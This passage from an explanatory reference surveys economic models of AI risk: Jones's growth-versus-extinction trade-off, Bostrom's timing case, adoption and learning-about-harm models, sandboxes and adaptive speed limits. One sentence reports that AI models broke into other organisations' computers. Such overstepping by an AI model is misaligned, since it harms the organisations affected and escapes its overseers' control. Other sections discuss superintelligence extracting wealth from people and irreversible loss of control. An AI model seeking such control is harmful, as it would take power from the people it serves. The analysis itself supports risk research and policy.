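A defender could let ordinary benefits break such ties, and Stewart has a second proof against a version of the principle without the clause about ties. A rule that always put catastrophe first would also give up a cure for cancer to make a collapse one-billionth less likely. A fixed limit on risk, like those in building codes, avoids both problems because benefits still decide among the options below the limit. But it needs at least a rough probability, so it suits cases where experts can put the chance of disaster between, say, 1% and 5%. Sunstein thinks such bounded uncertainty is much more common than total ignorance.

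### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known attempt to measure AI's gains and the risk of catastrophe on one scale. He circulated it as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, in 2023 and published it in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow very quickly but might kill everyone. An imaginary planner, who wants to maximise the whole population's expected welfare, chooses T, the number of years to run the AI before switching it off for good.

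While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so after T years it rises from c₀ to c = c₀ exp(gT), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The AI might also end the world, at an annual hazard rate h, so the chance that humanity survives T years is exp(−hT). To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume c for ever.

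Let u(c) be the welfare that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to exp(−hT) × u(c). Running the AI slightly longer costs h × u(c), which is the extra chance of death multiplied by what people would lose. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner should carry on while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the rule for stopping:

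v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / h

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a typical estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with about 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose.

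How fast welfare rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often use log utility, where risk aversion is 1 and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When risk aversion is 2, welfare has a ceiling. If today's average consumption counts as 1 and a year of life today is worth 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth could make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today.

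Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. If the annual risk of catastrophe, h, is 1%, then g/h is 10, and the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, c. The logarithm must reach 4, so consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. With risk aversion of 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%.

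| Risk aversion | Years of AI if h = 1% | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction | Years of AI if h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

If the hazard h is 2% a year, g/h is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, at any level of risk aversion. The same is true for any hazard above about 1.7% a year, which is g (10%) divided by 6.

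Jones says that his hazard figures are "completely made up", so the table can't be used to set policy. But it does show how much the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. With log utility, raising the hazard from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of AI use from four decades to zero, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two.

Under the formula, whether the AI is worth the risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would want the AI running even at a hazard of 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of their own consumption, and would refuse even at 1%. They differ because an extra dollar does more for the poorer person, not because that person's life matters less. This disagreement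 is lost when the choice is modelled as a single planner's, with an average v.

Jones's simple model assumes no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, instead assumes the economy grows by 2% a year when the AI is off, and spreads the danger over time. In the case that changes most, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another, the planner no longer switches the AI on. This is a marginal comparison, since only growth beyond what people would have had anyway counts in AI's favour.

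Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The pause reduces welfare in most cases because it postpones this growth. It raises welfare only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the planner gives the distant future a lot of weight or the pause achieves the larger reduction in hazard. The gains reach about 3% of the value of the whole future, while the losses are around 0.4%. Houlden warns against taking the results literally, but they illustrate that the value of a pause depends on how much safer it makes the AI.

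### Why longer lives change the answer

AI might also help people live longer, and Jones finds that this matters far more than making them richer. In a second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, 1% of people die each year and consumption grows by 2% a year. AI raises that growth to 10%.

If AI brings only growth, a planner with risk aversion of 2 should accept a chance of extinction of up to 4.9%. If it made everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because welfare is already close to its ceiling. But if fast growth comes with a halving of the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. With risk aversion of 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%.

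In Jones's example, future welfare loses 2% of its value a year, half because the planner discounts the future and half because people die. A constant yearly welfare u is then worth u/0.02 today. Halving the death rate lowers the 2% to 1.5% and raises the value to u/0.015, which is a third more. A one-in-four chance of losing everything exactly cancels that gain, so the planner would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for the longer lives alone, with no increase in consumption. Extra years of life keep adding welfare, unlike extra wealth, which soon adds little. Jones describes extinction and mortality as being "in the same units".

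The result assumes that the only alternative to risky AI is never developing advanced AI. If a safe route would instead bring the same cures five years later, then by the same arithmetic the highest chance of extinction worth accepting to have them now drops from 25% to about 2.4%. So the prospect of cures, though a strong argument against giving up advanced AI permanently, is a much weaker argument against delaying it by a few years.

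In this model, a planner who hardly discounts the future will accept almost no risk if AI makes people rich but not longer-lived, because all future generations are at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same planner can accept a risk above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. This result again assumes that AI comes either now or never. Delaying the cures from 2035 to 2050 would matter little to people born in 500 years, whereas humanity's survival would matter a great deal.

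Jones points out that the model also leaves out safety research, which might reduce the danger while people wait. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

### A loss that kills nobody

Most of the feared damage to economies, media and politics would leave nearly everyone alive, and even a hostile superintelligence might do the same. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a machine that cared nothing for people could still have reason to take only part of what they produce, as a prudent autocrat taxes subjects rather than ruining them. The worst outcome would occur only if people could neither punish the machine nor escape to a rival, and the machine cared little about the future. The argument assumes that human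 work would remain worth taxing, which is doubtful if machines can do the same work more cheaply. But it describes an outcome that Jones's model leaves out, in which people survive but are permanently poorer.

The following illustration is this reference's own, though it borrows Jones's utility functions. Suppose that a new generation of AI would raise everybody's consumption by 10% for ever if things go well, and lower it by 30% for ever if they go badly. The loss is somewhat larger than the fall in American output between 1929 and 1933, and it never ends. Let p be the chance of the bad outcome. The gamble breaks even when

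(1 − p) × u(1.1) + p × u(0.7) = u(1)

With log utility, a 10% rise in consumption raises utility by 0.095 and a 30% fall lowers it by 0.357. The gamble therefore breaks even when the chance of the bad outcome is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.357), or about 21%. The break-even chance is 17.5% with risk aversion of 2, and 25% for someone who cares only about average consumption. If the bad outcome is extinction, the loss is the whole value of life, which is 6 in the same units, and the break-even chance with log utility falls to about 1.6%.

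Two variations put the earlier objections into numbers. In one, the average loss is still 30%, but half the population loses 60% and the other half loses nothing. In the other, a slower path would bring an 8% gain with no risk of the loss, so the risky path's 10% gain would be only two percentage points higher.

| Case | Break-even chance, log utility | Break-even chance, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
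| 10% gain against a 30% loss for everyone | 21.1% | 17.5% |
| The same average loss, but it falls on half the population | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| A slower path would safely bring 8% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 10% gain against extinction | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Whether a slower path is available matters much more than the choice of utility function. A person who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of lasting economic damage should take the gamble if the alternative is no gain, and refuse it if most of the gain is available without the danger. Whether the loss is permanent matters about as much. If it lasted only ten years and the planner discounted the future at 2% a year, the break-even chance with log utility would rise from 21% to about 60%.

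Economic destabilisation can therefore be put on the same scale as economic benefits, and the acceptable risk is much higher than for extinction. Harm to politics and media is harder to include because the formula covers only consumption. A country that grew 10% richer while losing its free elections would count as a success. An economist could ask citizens what share of their income they would give up to keep free elections, and add the answer to the loss. This works only for people who are willing to put a price on elections, and it undercounts the harm if a government that nobody can remove later makes worse decisions.

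### Bostrom's case for speed

Nick Bostrom, whose paperclip story made him one of the best-known writers on extinction by AI, begins his argument with the about 170,000 people who die every day. Aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

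In his simplest model, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a chance x of killing everyone, and otherwise achieving this, would therefore raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

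Bostrom also models delays of different lengths, because the choice is seldom between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. In these later versions, safety research lowers the danger over time and people value the next decade of life more than one centuries away, so the best delay is usually a few years. One table in the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes strong risk aversion and a danger that falls by 10% a year. The best wait is about two years if the danger starts at 20%, and nine years if it starts at 50%. If safety research made no progress, a planner facing a 50% chance of disaster would launch immediately, since waiting would not reduce the danger. Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study.

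In this argument, Bostrom counts destabilisation only as an increase in the death rate. He mentions that AI just short of superintelligence might damage political processes and people's ability to know what is true, and treats this as a reason not to linger at that stage. That makes sense if superintelligence would repair the damage, but if launching it required working governments and trustworthy information, the same damage would be a reason to slow down earlier. He accepts, however, that better medicine from weaker AI would greatly reduce the harm of waiting, since more of the people now alive would survive the wait.

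Bostrom states that his calculation counts only people who are already alive. On this view, human extinction is bad because some eight billion people die, and the loss of everyone who might have lived later does not count. He leaves the view that includes those later people for future work, though he notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view if they made extinction less likely. Häggström finds the restriction irresponsible. He worries that policymakers will take the conclusion as advice, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

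Häggström also thinks the model misdescribes the people it does count. He expects that few ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many care about future generations, and Bostrom's model gives that preference no weight. Overriding it for their own good would be extreme paternalism, and Häggström is shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent.

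Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, made similar objections. One wrote that a surgical patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas in Bostrom's models a planner chooses for everybody. Another argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for a very small chance of immortality, and humanity might well be extinct by now. A third cited a footnote where Bostrom says that the chance of doom could also represent the share of the population that dies. On the simplest model, then, killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would be no worse than a 97% chance that everybody dies. Almost everyone would find the first proposal monstrous, and the second would also risk leaving no survivors.

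Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he does not endorse this view as the whole of morality, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He compared the situation to surgery, where the patient makes the decision but still benefits from someone working out the odds. Another reader defended him by pointing out that people have fewer children than ever and spend far more on the living than on the distant future. The reader also cited a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly.

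Both sides have a point about preferences, since people care about the future of humanity and care more about their own families. But the 97% figure depends on having no concern for humanity's future, and even modest concern lowers it a great deal. Bostrom's point that delay also has victims holds up better, and anyone who proposes a delay should count them.

The argument gives little support to AI assistance as it exists now, because it depends on the prospect of a cure for ageing, which current chatbots do not offer. Bostrom also does not claim that his models settle policy. He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or require enforcement so strong that it moves society towards totalitarianism, which is itself a form of destabilisation.

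### What prevention is worth

The choice so far has been about how fast to develop AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that companies will develop it anyway and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. He starts from COVID-19, which threatened to kill around 0.3% of people. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response, mostly through reduced activity. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

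American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 is between 5% and 10% of output a year, without accounting for whether the spending would reduce the risk.

Jones's model adds that allowance. In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining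 third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These figures give no weight to future generations, so the argument is a useful answer to people who think that concern about extinction rests on exotic philosophy. Its weak point is that nobody knows what the first extra billion dollars of safety research would achieve, let alone 8% of world output, which is trillions of dollars a year.

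The same approach works for harm that kills nobody. With log utility and the figures from this reference's illustration, removing a 1% chance of a permanent 30% loss would be worth about 0.36% of everyone's consumption every year from now on, compared with 5.8% for removing a 1% chance of extinction. For an average American, who consumed about $56,000 in 2023, that is roughly $200 a year for the loss and $3,300 for extinction. The smaller sum comes to nearly $70 billion a year for the whole country, which would pay for substantial unemployment insurance, election security and local journalism.

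## When to wait and when to learn by using AI

In Jones's model, the planner knows the danger from the start and learns nothing more about it. Real governments learn as they go, but what they learn helps only while they can still act on it. A government has a reason to hold off on uses of AI it could not undo if it expects the evidence to arrive anyway, but it has a reason to allow some use if it can get the evidence only by watching people use AI. Economists have modelled both situations since 2023, and they disagree mainly about where evidence of harm comes from.

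### Waiting for evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Their examples include disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. After a disaster, every sector that can return to the old technology does so, while the sectors that can't switch back keep doing damage permanently. The damage grows as the technology improves, since a better language model also writes better disinformation.

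Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, however many or few sectors use the technology, so in this model people learn purely by waiting. A planner who cares about total output minus damage should let a sector adopt the new technology when

αQ₁ − Q₀ > μλη × [Q₀/(ρ − γ₀) + (d − α)Q₁/(ρ − γ₁)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year. Q₁ and Q₀ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Their product is the chance that the sector gets trapped this year.

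The square bracket is the loss from being trapped. Its first term is the value of everything the sector would have produced with the old technology from then on. Its second is the amount by which the damage, d times Q₁ a year, exceeds the new technology's output. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and the old and new technologies grow at rates γ₀ and γ₁.

In their 2023 working paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman choose values for their model's parameters. They set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, double the median expert estimate of existential risk in a survey they cite, to include lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so λ is 5% a year. Half of all uses are irreversible. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows at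 2% a year, and the new one starts at the same quality and grows at either 2.6% or 3.8%. α is 1 everywhere.

Twenty years after the start, with growth of 2.6%, a sector whose damage would be twice its output should wait. The new technology now produces about 13% more than the old, but getting trapped would mean losing the equivalent of 130 years of the old technology's current output. The chance of a disaster has fallen to 8.4%, so the chance of getting trapped this year is 0.084 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.2%. The expected loss is therefore 27% of a year's output, more than the 13% gain. Ten years later the gain is 20% and the expected loss is 18%, so the sector should go ahead.

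Solving the condition for damage gives D, the largest damage a sector can threaten and still adopt. This is equation 7 of the working paper, where R is the quality of the old technology divided by that of the new:

(D − α)/(ρ − γ₁) = (α − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − γ₀)

After 30 years at 2.6% growth, R is 0.835 and μ is 5.3%. The right side is about 125 − 42, or 83. Multiplying this by ρ − γ₁ = 0.014 gives 1.16, so D is 2.16. Damage is spread evenly from 1 to 5, so 29% of sectors fall below 2.16.

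| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

At 2.6% growth, no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years. This is hard to reconcile with AI assistance, which hundreds of millions of people already find useful. The result arises partly because the new technology in the equation starts out no better than the old. If it were 30% better from the first day, 41% of sectors would be using it after 20 years instead of 3%. Reversibility matters even more. If only a tenth of uses were irreversible, rather than half, the share after 20 years would be 78%.

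So the calibration is a poor guide to timing for AI, but the reasoning behind the condition is sound. A modest gain today does not justify a small chance of permanent damage many times larger than that gain, and a planner who expects to know more in a few years should take that into account.

### Why faster growth can slow adoption

The last two columns of the table show that, surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, at least after about 22 years, when the two paths cross.

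The reason is the size of the loss from being trapped. Permanent damage that grows at 2.6% a year, discounted at 4%, adds up to about 71 times this year's damage. If it grows at 3.8%, it adds up to 500 times, because each later year counts almost as much as the present one. For the same reason, a few years' delay loses relatively little, since most of the technology's value lies far in the future and the planner will still get it.

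Acemoglu and Lensman derive this result for damage larger than the new technology's output. In the published version, they show that faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller. The argument therefore applies to AI that might wreck an electoral system, not to tools such as a better spelling checker.

This conclusion is also a weak basis for policy because it depends on one percentage point of the discount rate. With a rate of 5% instead of 4%, equation 7 gives 58% of sectors after 30 years at the slower growth rate and 89% at the faster one, which reverses the order. Some sectors should still wait decades at the higher rate, so the caution about irreversible uses still holds.

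### Why firms adopt too early

A firm deciding for itself makes the same calculation as the planner but counts only the damage it will suffer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms bear the square root of the social damage, so a sector that would do damage of four times its output would bear only twice its output. At 2.6% growth, firms in about 92% of sectors would be using the new technology after 30 years, but the best share at that point is 29%.

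Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation on social media might be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for the platforms that carry it. If so, one of the most dangerous sectors would be among the first to adopt AI.

In principle, a tax on each sector could correct both mistakes. In the second-to-last example, where the damage is four times the sector's output and the firm bears half of it, the right tax after 20 years would be about 30% of the new technology's output. But a government would need detailed knowledge to set hundreds of such taxes, and a single rate for all sectors would delay adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt.

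Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving firms unregulated, provided that firms bear less than the full damage. The regulator still has to rank sectors by risk, but a rough ranking is enough. The European Union's AI Act has such a ranking, with stricter rules for AI in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

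### Harm that shows only in use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the logic of this model but rejects its assumption that evidence comes with time alone. He calls learning of that kind "lab learning". It works for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as they do outside, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

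If people can learn about a harm only through deployment, a pause merely delays its discovery. For example, researchers could show in a laboratory that chatbots make homework harder to assess, but they could not easily show how pupils and teachers would respond over several years. They might also approve a new social media algorithm whose effects appear only when millions of people use it.

Gans's model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period. The AI has a probability μ of being harmful, in which case it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The second period counts β times as much as the first. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who use it, so universal use would show for certain whether it is harmful.

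Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, people should use the AI when b is greater than μd, which here means when the chance of harm is below about 33%.

Now suppose that use reveals harm and people can stop. Full use in the first period is worth b − μd. In the second period, people carry on only if the AI has proved safe, which has a chance of 1 − μ and brings b. The total is

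b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

Setting this to at least zero and collecting the terms in μ gives

μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

With these numbers the limit is 1.9/3.9, or about 49%. The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 90%, but Gans's derivation gives a plus sign. Testing a chance of 50% confirms the plus sign, because the expected loss of 0.5 in the first period is larger than the expected gain of 0.45 in the second.

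Between 33% and 49%, people should start using an AI that they expect to do more harm than good, because they can learn from using it and stop if they were right. This argument is Gans's main addition to the debate.

If people cannot stop using the AI, discovering that it is harmful helps nobody once everybody uses it. The last person to start gains b − μd on average in the first period, but with probability μ also suffers a net loss of d − b in the second. Full use is therefore best only if b − μd is at least βμ(d − b), which here means a chance of harm of up to about 21%. Above that, it is better for only some people to start, so that the rest can learn from them. The table gives the best share of people to start in the first period.

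| Chance that the AI is harmful | Use reveals nothing | Use reveals harm and people can stop | Use reveals harm but people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 25% | Everyone | Everyone | 78% |
| 30% | Everyone | Everyone | 59% |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | 46% |
| 45% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 55% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In the last column, even a partial start stops being worthwhile at about 37%. (The manuscript's printed bound works out at 42%, where the expected value is already negative.)

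Measures that limit the damage also move these thresholds. Gans mentions social security, education, cybersecurity and tools against misinformation. If they cut the damage from 3 to 2, full irreversible use would be acceptable up to a 34% chance of harm instead of 21%.

The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman depends mainly on how much laboratories can find out. Take the same numbers, with irreversible use and a 30% chance of harm. If 1 is the benefit of a period of full use, the expected value is 0.19 if everyone starts at once and 0.28 if the best share, 59%, starts. If everyone waits while a laboratory looks for the harm, and the laboratory has a 50% chance of finding it, the expected value is 0.36. Waiting is better than the partial start if the laboratory's chance of finding the harm is above about 35%. Nobody has measured that chance for the harms in question. It is probably high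 for a model that helps hackers, since testers can try to hack things with it, and low for the effect of chatbots on an election.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of Gans's work, concludes that people have little choice but to go ahead unless they can learn during a pause or are very worried. This overlooks the option of going ahead on a small scale. In his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments to identify harms while the damage can still be limited.

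### How large a trial has to be

Small trials look unattractive in Gans's model because the chance of discovering a harm rises only in proportion to the number of users. A well-designed trial can have a much higher chance of discovering it. If a trial with 10% of people were certain to reveal the harm, it would be worth running up to an 83% chance of harm if participants could stop, and up to 72% if they could not. At a 30% chance of harm, even an irreversible trial would be worth 0.59, twice as much as the best partial start in Gans's model.

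*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) bases its proposal on such trials. A regulator either allows a release or requires the developer to test the system on a limited number of users first. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it widely or must withdraw it. More than 50 financial regulators already use sandboxes of this sort, following Britain's in 2015, and American and German authorities test self-driving cars in a similar way. The paper also cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model, as an example of a developer limiting its own release to learn about the risks.

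They prefer approval to taxes because developers tend to be optimistic. A company that thinks its product is harmless expects to pay almost nothing under a tax on harm, so the tax hardly slows it down. The regulator could raise the rate to compensate, but it doesn't know how optimistic the company is. By contrast, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than a ban. But it assumes that companies and regulators start from the same estimate of the danger, and the public quarrel over AI since September suggests that they don't.

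Small trials may not detect destabilisation. A trial of an AI tutor in 50 schools can show whether children learn less, but a trial of automated hiring in one town cannot show what would happen to wages if every employer in the country did the same, because people in the town can look for work elsewhere. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by setting a minimum number of users below which a test may reveal nothing. In the extreme case, that number is the whole population. Harms to an economy, a media system or a political system are often close to this extreme. They appear fully only when AI is so widely used that going back is already difficult, so neither a small trial nor a general release is a good way to discover them.

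### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People can learn by waiting and by using a technology at the same time, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal something about the technology. Some side effects appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and people have lived with it for long enough.

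The company may know more than the regulator. It also has more reason to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator does not know what the company knows or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best result in the worst case.

They find that the regulator should cap the technology's expansion at the pace it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The cap rises as reassuring evidence arrives and stays where it is when the evidence is bad. Below the cap, the company may do as it likes and pays nothing. In a welfare office, the rule might allow software to decide 5% of claims this year and 20% next year if audits find few errors. These percentages are illustrative, as the model does not supply any.

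If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice. If the company moves more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen something worrying. Because it cares less about harm than society does, any caution that benefits the company benefits society even more. Taxing the company for approaching the cap would add nothing to what the proof guarantees, and a fixed cap would not adjust as people learn more.

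Of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive cap is also the only one that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided technology advances in a finite number of steps. This helps in practice because companies that expect a government to give in will plan for that.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a limit on speed gives people time to build institutions and safeguards, but they doubted that AI already needed one. They wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it.

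### Delay that has to produce something

In all these models except the last extension, waiting is passive, and evidence either arrives or does not. The economist Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, treats delay as time for work that may not succeed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises not to delay any stage of AI development by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides.

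The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than estimates. At full speed, AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The government may add 12 months to the original 18, which gives it 30. If research turns out to be less than 57% as productive as assumed, the government must break one of its promises.

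Li Gan also describes a plan that would work if research were at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety alone, then develops its models along the original path. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development takes an eighth of the company's computers instead of half, and the rest are still used for safety research. At that productivity, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

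Under this approach, customers receive no AI assistance for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, another version reduces this loss to 4.1% but leaves a risk of 8%. Few models of AI risk compare the loss to users with the reduction in danger, and the comparison is more useful than the particular figures.

Delay can also increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that cut the computing power for developing new models would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

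These results concern a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so they do not transfer directly to unemployment or propaganda, but a delay should still have a purpose. A parliament that postpones automated welfare decisions by two years gains little unless somebody uses the time to write rules for appeals, train inspectors and test the software on old cases. If that work takes five years, a two-year delay is too short, however worried its members are.

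### Which uses people can undo

In all the models, whether people can stop using AI matters at least as much as how likely the harm is. Real uses of AI differ widely in how easily people can stop.

| Use | How far people could undo it | When harm would appear |
|---|---|---|
| A drafting tool in one office | Almost entirely, within weeks | Soon, in the office's own letters |
| AI tutors and chatbots in schools | Partly: a school can drop its tutor, but pupils keep their own chatbots | Over years, in what pupils can do without help |
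| Automated decisions across a public administration | Hardly at all once the experienced staff have left | Some errors at once, loss of accountability perhaps only in a crisis |

An office that dislikes its drafting tool can cancel the subscription, and its clerks will still know how to write letters, so Gans's argument applies fully here. The office should try the tool even if it has doubts, and record any mistakes, because it won't learn anything from using the tool without measuring the results.

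Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as their example of irreversible use, because schools may be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans uses schools as an example of a place where the harm does not show up in laboratories. Both are right, so schools are the hardest of the three cases. The best option is probably to compare schools that introduce an AI tutor with similar schools that introduce it two or three years later. The pupils who wait lose some benefit, but no country has to risk a whole generation's learning.

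Public administration needs the most caution. A ministry that replaces its caseworkers with software loses people who know the rules and the exceptions, and it could take many years to train replacements. It will also have rebuilt its records and procedures around one supplier. A cap like Koh and Sanguanmoo's suits this case well, with a low starting share and enough staff kept on to take the work back.

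Governments were able to phase out leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer because substitutes existed, although they cost more. Nuclear power was harder to redirect. Gans recounts that heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer, but light-water designs won because the American navy had chosen them for submarines and companies built on that work. By the time people had doubts about safety, the alternatives had fallen far behind.

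A use of AI that any one person can undo may still be irreversible for a society. Each office can stop using its AI drafting tool, but if every office has stopped hiring junior staff for ten years, there will be no experienced staff to hire.

Reversibility is also partly a choice, although the models treat it as a given probability. A ministry can keep some caseworkers practised in deciding cases themselves, require records that other software can read, and rehearse a return to manual decisions. This uses up part of the savings, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, making most uses reversible brought adoption forward by decades. People who want the benefits of AI soon therefore have good reason to pay for these measures.

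The models also assume that the chance of harm, the range of damage and the rate at which evidence arrives are known, but for AI these figures are mostly guesses. Another assumption is that somebody will recognise the harm when it comes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, every period without bad news is reassuring, which is reasonable for a sudden disaster. But harm that builds up slowly, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, may produce no clear signal for ten years, and the absence of bad news during that time should give little reassurance.

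## How gradual change could destabilise institutions, and what slows it

People need to know how a harm would work to watch for it when it builds up over years without a clear signal. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment expect AI to provide one service after another more cheaply, and so gradually remove the incentives for economies, media and governments to serve ordinary people. Researchers who regard AI as a normal technology expect laws, habits and slow organisations to spread the change over decades. The two groups disagree about how fast the change will come, and even more about what people will do in the time they have.

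### Why institutions serve people

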